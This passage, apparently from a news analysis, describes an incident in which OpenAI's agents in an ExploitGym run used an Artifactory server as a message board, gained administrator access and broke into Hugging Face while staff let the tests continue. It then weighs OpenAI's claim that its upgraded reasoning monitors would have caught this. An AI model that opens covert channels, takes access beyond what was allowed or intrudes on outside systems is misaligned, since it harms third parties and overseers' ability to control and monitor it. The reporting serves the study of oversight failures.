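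More logging would not have been enough either, because OpenAI's staff had already found the message board. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the server failed on July 4, further investigation found that agents had gained administrator access. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication, and the tests resumed on July 7.

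OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment where it runs such agents and expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about finding the board. But OpenAI made the monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so their performance on this incident is weak evidence of how well they would detect a channel nobody has seen before.
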